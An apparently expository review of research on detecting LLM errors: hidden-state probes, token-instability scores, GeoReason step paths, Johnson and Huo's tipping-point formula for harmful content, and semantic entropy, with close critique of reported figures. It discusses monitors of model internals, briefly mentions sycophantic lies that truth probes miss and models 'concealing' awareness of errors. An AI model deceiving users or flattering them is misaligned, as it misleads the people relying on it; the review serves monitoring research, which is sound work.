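The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. The researchers trained the probe on 100 problems, each labelled by whether the model's final answer was wrong. They chose the best layer by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four-fifths of the problems and testing on the rest. For five models, they also tested the finished probe on 200 new problems.

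| Model | Share of problems solved | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.39 | 0.936 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.76 | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 | 0.762 | not reported |
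| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.53 | 0.956 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.33 | 0.977 | not reported |

The headline figure of 0.95 comes from the 3B model, the only one to exceed 0.9 on new problems. The probe for the 1.5B model scored nearly as high in cross-validation but fell to 0.72 on new problems, so the high cross-validated scores of the 32B and 72B models may not hold on new problems either. Most of the probes were useful on new problems but far from perfect.

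Oddly, the 72B model solved only a third of the problems, fewer than the 3B model. Yuan and colleagues limited these traces to 512 tokens, and the larger model may have written longer solutions that were cut off. A truncated trace would count as wrong, and a probe at its last token could easily detect that the solution was unfinished. This would explain both the low accuracy and the very high AUROC, but it is a guess, because they don't report how many traces reached the limit.

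For the 3B model, the probe detected errors better than other methods did. Agreement among five attempts gave an AUROC of 0.82, and asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.72. The model's confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 4.87 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones (AUROC 0.67). In 65% of wrong traces, the model rated its confidence at 4 or 5 while the probe put the chance of an error above one half.

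In one example, the model was asked how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. It correctly computed 260 litres a day, but then multiplied by 30 instead of 7 and reported full confidence. The probe estimated a 0.93 probability of error. The error is visible in the model's reply, but the reply doesn't acknowledge it. Yuan and colleagues describe such cases as awareness that the model conceals, but the probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

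### The first step, and the difficulty of the problem

The signal appears early, which is a stronger reason to call it hidden. A probe for the 3B model predicted the outcome from the hidden state at the end of the first reasoning step with an AUROC of 0.79. A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same step reached 0.59. The researchers say the first step captures 98% of the full trace's performance. That percentage compares 0.787 with 0.800, the full-trace result on a sample of 89, not with the 0.95 they report elsewhere.

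The gap between 0.79 and 0.59 is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the probe is 0.63 to 0.84, and the sample size for the same figure is 89 in one table and 200 in another. A count of words is also a weak baseline, since it doesn't capture how an argument proceeds.

Hidden states may lose much of their advantage over simple text features when a language model judges the text instead. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model that runs the same layers several times for each token. After 48 tokens of reasoning, in replies that had not yet stated an answer, a probe on hidden states predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. Simple features of the text gave 0.515. But a language model fine-tuned to judge the visible text did about as well as the hidden states when comparing different questions. The probe still had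 some predictive signal when comparing two replies to the same question, where differences in question difficulty can't help it. Only 45 of the 412 replies were wrong, so the estimates are rough.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to rule out problem difficulty as an explanation. They generated five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong traces within each problem that had both. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The paper's text reports effects of 0.55 to 0.83, all statistically significant, but its table lists 0.55 for the 3B model, 0.63 for the 7B, 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 for the 14B. No effect in the table reaches 0.83, and an effect of 0.13 on 18 problems is much too small to be significant. For the DeepSeek reasoning model, the effect was −0.30, so wrong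 traces had lower error scores than right ones, although with only 14 usable problems this could be chance.

These effects can be converted into AUROCs on the assumption that the two groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 3B model's 0.55 becomes an AUROC of about 0.65, the 7B model's 0.63 becomes 0.67, and the 14B model's 0.13 becomes 0.54. The 3B probe therefore falls from 0.95 across different problems to roughly 0.65 within the same problem. Much of what it detects appears to be which problems the model finds hard. There is probably some information about the individual trace as well, but far less than the headline suggests.

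### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways of using the signal to repair the errors it detects. They concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

In the steering experiment, they subtracted the probe's direction from the hidden state while the model was reasoning:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, then fell to 47% at the strongest setting. The 7B model's rose from 60% to at most 64%.

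This is a poor test at high strength, because an $\alpha$ of 1 removes the component along the direction, but an $\alpha$ of 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. A trace whose component pointed away from error would then point strongly towards it. The probe also works on rescaled hidden states, but the formula applies the probe's weights to unscaled ones, so the edit may partly miss the direction that the probe detects. The test also lacked a comparison with random directions of the same size.

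For the next method, the researchers generated several traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 traces, this gave 62% accuracy for the 3B model, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For the 7B model, it gave 70%, compared with 72% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 traces was right for about 90% of the problems, so better selection could have raised accuracy considerably. This method doesn't test whether the hidden states cause errors, because choosing among finished traces doesn't change any hidden state. Its poor results are consistent with the probe's weak separation of right and wrong traces within problems, since a probe that mostly detects hard problems is little help in choosing between answers to the same problem.

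Self-correction doesn't test the cause either, because the models were poor at repairing their work however accurately errors were detected. Asking them to review and revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points. Asking for a revision only where the researchers knew the answer was wrong raised accuracy by just one point.

The remaining test is patching, which the researchers consider the strongest. For problems with both right and wrong traces, they inserted hidden states from a right trace into a new attempt, either replacing the original states or blending the two. They also tried subtracting the error direction on the same problems. The table shows the share of correct answers.

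| Change to the hidden states | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Replace with states from a right trace | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Blend in 30% | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Blend in 50% | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Subtract error direction, α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Subtract error direction, α = 2 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

An equal blend did much more damage than full replacement, which would be strange if all that mattered was how closely the states resemble those of a successful trace. This is probably because the blend creates a state that neither trace would produce. Even full replacement inserts states from a text with different words in different places, while the later computation still draws on the earlier tokens of the new attempt. When a patch breaks the output in this way, it can't show whether the error signal had a causal role.

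The last two rows suggest the opposite for the 7B model, whose accuracy rose from 33% to 47% when the researchers subtracted the error direction. They don't report how many problems they used, but all the 7B figures are consistent with 15, which would mean the model went from five correct answers to seven. A set that small can neither establish an effect nor rule one out. The four experiments show that the signal is hard to exploit with these tools, but they don't settle whether it contributes to the errors.

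Patching can carry useful information between runs of a model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) inserted hidden states from written reasoning into runs where the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of these states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Because most patches failed, success depends on choosing the right state, and a few failures with arbitrary states are only weak evidence that patching cannot work.

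### Writing the probe's answer into the model

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, changed many answers with a more careful intervention. They trained two probes on the same hidden states. The knowledge probe learns to predict the correct option, and the prediction probe learns to predict the option the model will choose. Each probe gives one score per option, and the two sets of scores can disagree.

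The gap in accuracy between the knowledge probe and the model's own answers varied widely by subject. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct option 56.7% of the time, while the probe identified it 76.3% of the time. The probe's lead was 4.1 points on multiple-choice arithmetic without written reasoning, and ranged from −0.6 to 3.4 points across two models on five tests of factual and scientific knowledge. The near-zero gaps on those five tests suggest that models do not generally store facts that they fail to report.

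Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to a hidden state that brings the prediction scores into line with the knowledge scores:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{pred}}\left(W_{\text{pred}}^\top W_{\text{pred}}\right)^{-1}\left(z_{\text{know}} - z_{\text{pred}}\right)$$

Here $W_{\text{pred}}$ holds the weights of the prediction probe, and $z_{\text{know}}$ and $z_{\text{pred}}$ are the scores from the two probes. The correction is different for every question, unlike in ordinary steering. Applying it at six layers raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, compared with 62.3% for ordinary steering. Qwen 2.5 7B improved less, from 58.8% to 64.1%.

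This is good evidence that the directions found by the prediction probe influence the model's choice, but weaker evidence that the model had the right answer and failed to use it. Park and colleagues trained the knowledge probe on correct answers to other questions from the same dataset, so it could learn patterns in the dataset as well as facts from the model. In a set of questions about social stereotypes, for example, "undetermined" is correct about half the time. Llama chose it for 13 to 27% of questions and the probe for 38 to 51%. A classifier can become much more accurate on these questions by learning that "undetermined" is often right.

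The benefit also shrank outside multiple choice. When Qwen 2.5 7B wrote free-form answers to TruthfulQA questions, KAPPA raised its accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%, and on arithmetic it lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 90.7%. KAPPA therefore shows that a failure to repair errors in one setting doesn't generalise to every kind of answer, but it does not refute Yuan and colleagues' conclusion about long written reasoning.

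### When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

In these experiments, researchers have to infer from a probe that a model holds two incompatible pieces of information. They can also create the conflict themselves by writing a prompt that contradicts a fact the model has stored, such as one that states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks where it is.

*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) compared prompts that agreed with a model's stored answer with prompts that contradicted it. A linear probe on the middle layers could tell the two apart just before the model wrote the first token of its answer, but the probe was less accurate in later layers. A companion study, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), found no sign of the conflict in the early layers. It also found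 that values in the residual stream were distributed differently depending on whether the model went on to use the prompt or its stored answer, and it used probes to predict which one the model would use.

Such a prediction needs a demanding baseline, because models usually answer from the prompt rather than from memory. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single contradicting source in 94 to 100% of cases, however certain the stored fact was. For those models, a detector that always predicts "prompt" would be right almost every time without reading a hidden state. A probe should therefore be tested on whether it can identify the rare cases in which the model answers from memory.

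Earlier researchers had identified attention heads that seem to favour either information in the context ("context heads") or knowledge stored in the model ("memory heads"). *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which these heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict between the two sources. Intervening on one such head may therefore fail to steer the model reliably.

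A conflict of this kind is also not an error in itself. Following the prompt is correct if it contains yesterday's news and the model's memory is two years old, but not if the prompt contains a mistake or a deliberate falsehood. The probe detects that two answers are available, but someone still has to decide which source to trust.

### Probes on unfamiliar errors

A detector in real use would have to handle questions unlike those in its training set. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine, and found little sign of a shared signal for errors. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.5, but they did little better than a method that used only the token scores of the answer. The exceptions were pairs of tasks that call on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value,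 so a probe that had the errors exactly backwards would have received a perfect score.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar result when they tested their mathematics probes on a set of school science questions, where the AUROC was 0.54 to 0.55. For the 3B model, a probe trained on the science questions also reached only 0.54 on new ones, so in that case there may have been little to transfer. Internal detectors may suit some tasks better than others. Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency*, tested one on Qwen2.5-7B and got an AUROC of 0.79 on TruthfulQA and 0.70 on school arithmetic. A method that checks the written reasoning did worse on TruthfulQA (0.64) but better on arithmetic (0.77). Combining hidden states with the reasoning text gave 0.84 on TruthfulQA and 0.79 on arithmetic.

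Transfer can also work in only one direction. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict the outcome when a model checks its own answer. A probe trained on a task about whether one sentence follows from another reached an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia reached 0.587 on the sentence task.

A probe that separates true statements from false ones can fail when the wording changes slightly. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements separated true from false almost perfectly as early as the fourth layer. When "not" was added to the same kind of statement, probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they reversed true and false. Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms.

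Shared wording does not explain all transfer from one kind of statement to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined published probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. These probes classified Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while a classifier given only the words was at chance (49%). However, in a 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements classified just 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly.

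*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on several kinds of truth and dishonesty. Probes trained on one kind of factual truth worked well on the others, but they missed sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, but training it requires labelled examples of each kind of failure in advance.

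## Can instability during reasoning warn of a failure before it happens?

Most of these probes read one hidden state at a fixed point, such as the end of the question or the last token of the answer. Other researchers follow a model through a whole trace and look for where its reasoning becomes unstable. If the instability appears before the first mistaken step, it can predict the mistake. If it appears after that step but before the final answer, it is too late to predict the mistake but still leaves time to stop the attempt and start again.

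### Shifts and uncertainty in the next token

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, a different team from the one behind the deep-thinking ratio, measured instability from token probabilities alone. At each position $t$, they compute how far the next-token probabilities have shifted since the previous position and add their entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread:

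$$I_t = D_t + \lambda H_t, \qquad D_t = \text{JSD}(p_t, p_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = -\sum_x p_t(x)\ln p_t(x)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the researchers set the weight $\lambda$ to 1. They usually recorded only the 50 most likely tokens at each position and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. A trace's score, $S$, is its highest value of $I_t$.

Suppose only two tokens are possible and their probabilities flip from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The shift is about 0.37 and the entropy 0.33, so $I_t$ is 0.69. If the probabilities had stayed the same, the shift would be zero and $I_t$ would be 0.33. But two tokens that stay tied at (0.5, 0.5) also score 0.69, all of it from entropy, so $I_t$ doesn't distinguish a sudden reversal from steady indecision. With 50 tokens, entropy can reach 3.9, but the shift still can't exceed 0.69.

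The main experiment used the first 300 questions in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and limited each reply to 128 tokens. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.68 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and between 0.66 and 0.74 for Llama-3.2-1B, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the choice of tokens. The 0.74 is the least certain of these figures (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.83), because Llama got only about 28 of the 300 questions right in that setting.

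Chen and colleagues then tested six models on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from several passages. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | GSM8K, whole trace | GSM8K, first 50 tokens | HotpotQA, whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.687 | 0.618 | 0.662 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.692 | 0.598 | 0.675 |
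| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.714 | 0.654 | 0.568 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.643 | 0.565 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.644 | 0.581 | 0.654 |

The signal is above chance for every model, but too weak to rely on for a single answer. The middle column, the relevant one for early warning, never exceeds 0.66. On HotpotQA, five of the six models had the same AUROC for the first 50 tokens as for the whole answer, probably because most answers were shorter than 50 tokens, so those results don't show early warning.

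### Is it instability or plain uncertainty?

Almost all of the signal comes from entropy. For Llama-3.2-1B on the 300 questions, the highest entropy in the trace alone gave an AUROC of 0.650, compared with 0.657 for the combined score. The largest shift alone gave 0.511, which is close to chance, and 0.418 when measured over only the first 50 tokens.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the shift is uninformative because they recorded only the top 50 tokens, which can exaggerate differences between positions. A simpler explanation may be that different words are likely at neighbouring positions. After "twelve", a model might expect "apples", and after "apples", a full stop. If so, a near-total change of prediction is normal, and almost every trace will contain one.

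The order of the values also mattered little. When the researchers shuffled the values of $I_t$ within each trace and took the highest of the first 50, which amounts to sampling 50 positions at random, the AUROC fell from 0.664 to 0.617. The opening of a trace was therefore only slightly more informative than 50 random positions, and with 300 questions even that difference is uncertain.

Because the score uses only output probabilities, it says little about conflict inside the model. The paper does offer a theorem that links the output to the last hidden state, $h_t$:

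$$\text{JSD}(p_t, p_{t-1}) \ge \frac{\kappa_t^2\,\sigma_W^2}{8}\,\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert^2$$

Here $\sigma_W$ is the smallest effect that a hidden-state change of a given size can have on the token scores, and $\kappa_t$ reflects how strongly the probabilities respond to those scores. According to this inequality, a large change in the hidden state must produce a large shift in the output. A monitor would have to infer a large internal change from a visible shift, which the theorem doesn't support because the final decoding step may magnify a small change. When the model is almost certain of the next token, $\kappa_t$ is close to zero and the inequality puts almost no lower limit on the shift. The inequality doesn't include the middle layers, so a high score is no evidence that layers disagree.

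### Early and late peaks

Some correct traces also had high peaks. To see whether timing separates them from the failures, Chen and colleagues divided the position of the peak by the length of the trace for 100 traces from Llama-3.2-1B, this time using the full vocabulary. When the peak came in the first quarter, 46% of the answers were correct, compared with 35% for peaks in the second quarter and 14% for peaks in the second half. They call early peaks "corrective", because the model has time to recover, and late ones "destructive".

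The 14% is a rough estimate because only 14 traces peaked in the second half, and two of them ended in a right answer. The paper's theorem on late corrections adds little support. It assumes that a correction made too close to the end rarely leads to a right answer, which is nearly the same as its conclusion.

A live monitor couldn't use this rule, because the relative position of a peak depends on the final length of the trace. Token 40 is late in a 60-token solution but early in a 200-token one. The monitor also can't know which peak is the highest until the trace ends. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis within the first 50 tokens, which doesn't require knowing the final length. Accuracy was 54% when the peak came in the first quarter of that window, 47% in the second quarter and 28% in the second half. Earlier peaks again went with higher accuracy, but the 54% comes from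 only 13 traces.

In the 300-question runs, a warning at token 50 would come at most 78 tokens before the end. Nobody knows whether the warning would come before the mistake, because the researchers labelled only the final answers, not the step where each solution went wrong. Yuan and colleagues' probe gave a stronger signal at the end of the first reasoning step, but it needs access to hidden states and labelled examples.

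No version of the score can detect a model that is confidently wrong from beginning to end. Chen and colleagues call such answers "stable-but-wrong" and use them to explain a reversal on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. The AUROC there was 0.054, meaning that right answers almost always had higher instability than wrong ones. But the model got only eight of 300 questions right (2.7%), far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The scoring probably rejected many replies because of their format, so this result is weak evidence about reasoning.

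### Looking for the step that breaks the path

*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (Alvarez and Baheri, May 2026) introduced GeoReason, a method that uses hidden states to try to find the mistaken step. It averages the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens in a step, so each step becomes a single point and the trace becomes a path. The first error should appear as an abnormal jump in this path, compared with the ordinary increments of correct reasoning.

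Two of the measurements are the speed and acceleration of the path:

$$v_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1}\rVert, \qquad a_t = \lVert z_t - 2z_{t-1} + z_{t-2}\rVert$$

where $z_t$ is the position of step $t$ after a projection that keeps 16 directions. If the positions along one direction are 0, 1, 2 and 5, the speeds are 1, 1 and 3. The acceleration is 0 at the third point and 2 at the fourth, where the path jumps. To choose the directions, Alvarez and Baheri look for those in which first errors lie far from correct steps but correct steps vary little among themselves.

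The detector has two versions. The "teacher" uses labels showing which steps of a trace are correct, even in the traces it is tested on, and measures every step relative to the average of the correct ones. Nobody could deploy it, because anyone with those labels would already know where the error was. The "student" learns to imitate the teacher from hidden states alone and needs no labels after training.

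The table compares them on TruthfulQA and three other benchmarks. ProcessBench and PRM800K contain mathematical solutions with each step marked right or wrong, and HaluEval contains hallucinated text. The AUROC column shows how well each method classified individual steps, and the other columns show how often it located the first error.

| Benchmark | AUROC, teacher | AUROC, student | AUROC, linear probe | First error, teacher | First error, student | First error, token entropy |
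|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.910 | 0.750 | 0.678 | 68.7% | 34.4% | 46.3% |
| PRM800K | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.913 | 88.4% | 92.9% | 43.8% |
| HaluEval | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.786 | 68.7% | 78.6% | 42.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.900 | 93.2% | 96.8% | 68.5% |

The student beat the linear probe on all four benchmarks, but on ProcessBench it located the first error less often than a simple threshold on token entropy did. Alvarez and Baheri also count every step after the first error as wrong. Later steps are therefore more likely to be labelled wrong, so a detector can gain some AUROC just from a step's position in the trace.

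The student failed on models it hadn't been trained on. Its AUROC was about 0.94 when the researchers trained and tested it on the same model, but between 0.33 and 0.59 when they tested it on a different one. This isn't surprising, because nothing makes two separately trained networks use the same number in a hidden state for the same purpose. The student also did poorly on new kinds of text. When the researchers left one benchmark out of training and tested on it, the student scored 0.51 to 0.63, and on PRM800K it found the first error in only 9.7% of traces.

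The teacher's AUROC stayed above 0.90 on every combination of models, which Alvarez and Baheri take as evidence that errors have a common geometric signature. But the labels may explain part of this result. Points included in an average tend to lie closer to it than points left out. If four correct steps and one wrong step were all random draws from the same distribution, the expected squared distance from the average of the correct steps would be 0.75 times the variance for each correct step and 1.25 times for the wrong one. The teacher could therefore find a difference where none exists. Running it with randomly assigned labels would show how large this effect is. The teacher also did much worse on mathematics benchmarks left out of its training, with an AUROC of 0.59 on ProcessBench and 0.69 on PRM800K.

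GeoReason can't warn of an error in advance, because the student needs the complete text. It reads the trace both forwards and backwards, so its score for the third step depends on the tenth. A version that read only forwards might flag the first wrong step while the model was still writing, but it would still be detecting the mistake rather than predicting it. Ye and colleagues' probe, by contrast, sometimes showed that a calculation was invalid before the model wrote it. The benchmarks also consist largely of existing texts, so the hidden states often show how a model represents errors in something it reads, which may differ from how it represents its own errors.

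### A formula for tipping points

Johnson and Huo propose a method that could warn further ahead in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (*Patterns*, 2026). They derive a formula for how long a model will produce acceptable content before it turns to undesirable content. This is a different kind of anomaly from a wrong answer, because undesirable content may be false but may also be accurate and dangerous.

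They represent each kind of content by a vector, the average hidden state of six sample phrases at the next-to-last layer. For a question about the shape of the Earth, $B$ is the vector for desirable phrases such as "The Earth is round" and $D$ the vector for undesirable ones such as "The Earth is flat". $A$ is the vector for the prompt. In their simplified model, attention blends the prompt with what the model has written so far. The next piece of content is whichever of $B$ and $D$ has the larger dot product with this blend, which the authors compare to a compass needle. A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results, so it is larger when they are long and point the same way. The number of desirable pieces before the switch is

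$$n^* = \frac{(A\cdot B - A\cdot D)\,e^{A\cdot B/T}}{(B\cdot D - B\cdot B)\,e^{B\cdot B/T}}$$

rounded up, where $T$ is a constant set by the model's design.

Suppose that $A\cdot B$ is 0.5, $A\cdot D$ is 0.3, $B\cdot B$ is 0.6, $B\cdot D$ is 0.7 and $T$ is 1. The formula gives 1.81, so the model should write two good sentences and then a bad one. The prompt is closer to $B$ than to $D$, so the model starts with good content, but each good sentence moves the blend slightly towards bad content because $B$ has a larger dot product with $D$ than with itself. If the prompt were closer to $D$ than to $B$, the bad content would come immediately. If $B\cdot D$ were smaller than $B\cdot B$, the model would never switch.

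Earlier messages add their own terms to the numerator. A message with dot products of 0.1 with $B$ and 0.3 with $D$ would reduce the result from 1.81 to 0.60, so the switch would come after one good sentence.

Delayed switching is possible only if $D$ is longer than $B$, since otherwise $B$ could not have a larger dot product with $D$ than with itself. The forecast therefore depends on the lengths of the two averages as well as their directions. Those lengths might reflect the wording of the sample phrases as much as their meaning.

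### From GPT-2 to larger models

Johnson and Huo demonstrate the effect in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and no safety training. With almost no randomness in token choice, its answers to questions about vaccines, self-harm and hurting people switched between good and bad depending on earlier statements in the conversation about the shape of the Earth. The order of the questions also affected the replies, which were acceptable when "Are vaccines bad?" came first and troubling when it came last, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

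The February version tests the formula with three questions on each of six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, for a total of 18 cases. In 16 of them, the formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed. Always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13.

Even this comparison overstates how well the formula predicts. Johnson and Huo predict an immediate switch if, after the model has written one token, the hidden state for the text so far is at least as close to $D$ as to $B$, judged by dot product. They also use hidden states to decide when a switch has occurred, and for an immediate switch they apply the same comparison at the same token, so the 13 immediate cases were correct by definition. Only the other five cases test a forecast, and the formula classified three of them correctly.

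Anthropic's Claude and a human rater classified 704 generated sentences by meaning, as a check that doesn't use hidden states. In 16 of the 18 cases, their labels agreed with the hidden-state measure on whether bad content appeared. Both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which has similar hidden states to "The Earth is flat" but the opposite meaning. Off-topic and degenerate sentences also counted as bad, so a small model could count as "tipping" just because it rambled.

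*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) added a seventh model, Pythia-12B, and reported correct predictions in 19 of 21 cases. Its significance test compares this result with a coin flip, not with the rule that always predicts an immediate switch. According to Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue*, the version in *Patterns* also reports 19 of 21, and the method works worst when several answers compete or the meaning depends on a negative.

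Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, told Live Science that the formula reduces a huge system to one tiny component, and compared this to explaining a car by studying a spark plug. Xing also objected that the simplified model can't represent safety training, that the tests covered only old and basic models, and that the results were not significant. Johnson replied that the tested models have the same basic design as the most advanced ones and that some have billions of parameters.

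The physicists had already gone some way towards answering the first objection. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, concede that the single-component version involves "massive over-simplifications" and derive a condition for any number of layers. In the new version, the switch comes when the prompt's share of the blend falls to a critical value:

$$m = \frac{B\cdot(D-B)}{(A-B)\cdot(B-D)}$$

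With the numbers in the earlier example, this is one third. Extra layers delay the switch because each one adds more of the prompt back into the blend. But the derivation still leaves out the feed-forward networks and replaces the learned attention weights with a simple default, so Xing's objection still applies to much of what a model learns in training, including safety training.

The evidence from larger systems is less direct. In Pythia-12B, Johnson and Huo tracked how far a question about a flat Earth leaned towards $D$ at each layer. It leaned slightly towards the correct answer in the first few layers, then increasingly towards the false one, until the lean was 405 times its early size. The early value was close to zero, which inflates the ratio, but a question about the capital of France produced a ratio of only 25. This pattern develops within one pass through the network, so it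 shows disagreement between layers but gives no advance warning in the conversation.

The same paper also predicts that bad content in a conversation makes further bad content more likely, whatever the conversation's length. The physicists published this prediction in April 2025, eleven months before Stanford researchers released chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. In 207,443 chatbot replies from those logs, a higher share of earlier bad content raised the odds of a bad reply (odds ratio 4.7), while length made almost no difference (1.04). The prediction was made in advance, but many other theories would also predict that a harmful conversation stays harmful. The analysis used labels on the text, so it doesn't test whether the bad replies could have been predicted from hidden states.

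The formula doesn't require the reply's final length, and a monitor could recalculate it after every message. But someone must first write sample phrases for the particular kind of harm, and the monitor needs access to the model's hidden states. For an immediate switch, the warning comes after the first token of the reply, when the bad content has already begun. For a delayed switch, the warning could come several sentences ahead, which is a longer lead time than either of the other methods offers. Only three correct cases in the February tests support that, however.

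## When repeated attempts disagree, is the model wrong?

A simpler check than Johnson and Huo's forecast is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This requires neither hidden states nor sample phrases. If a question has one right answer, answers that differ in meaning can't all be right. For example, when ten answers split six, three and one, at least four of them are wrong. But ten identical answers can all be wrong too, because the model can repeat the same mistake.

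### From voting to SelfCheckGPT

Researchers used repeated attempts to improve answers before they used them to flag errors. In self-consistency, the model writes several reasoning traces for one question, and the most common final answer is chosen. Voting makes the model's usual answer more likely to be chosen, whether that answer is right or wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of attempts, a vote over three attempts is right 65% of the time, and a vote over eleven about 75%. If the model is right in only 40% of attempts, the same votes lower its accuracy to 35% and 25%.

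The answer a model gives most often is often right in practice, and voting beat picking a trace at random in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Xie and colleagues' method refines this idea by weighting each vote by how much the model's layers agree.

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, turned repeated attempts into a detector. It checks each sentence of a reply against several other replies to the same prompt, and treats a sentence that the others don't support as suspect. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later detector, includes a simple version that only counts words. It pools the reply with the other samples and estimates each word's probability as

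$$\hat{p}(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + 1}{\text{total words} + \text{distinct words}}$$

If the pool has 100 words, 40 of them distinct, a name that occurs ten times gets a probability of 11/140, or 0.079, and a name that occurs once gets 2/140, or 0.014. The detector treats the rare name as a possible fabrication. But a true statement in unusual words also looks rare, so the detector adds together the probabilities of words with very similar meanings.

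### Counting meanings instead of words

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) addressed the wording problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They were looking for what they call confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

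The method samples ten answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. The simplest version of semantic entropy then depends only on the sizes of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}\ln\frac{n_k}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers and $n_k$ the number in group $k$. Suppose ten answers to "Which planet has the most known moons?" include six that name Saturn, three that name Jupiter and one that names Uranus. The entropy is

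$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The entropy of the answers' meanings would be 0 if all ten named the same planet and 2.30 if they named ten different things. An entropy that compared wordings would also be 2.30 if all ten were worded differently, even if they all meant Saturn.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy detects wrong answers on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and arithmetic word problems, using open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC across 30 combinations of task and model was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a linear classifier on the final hidden state. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

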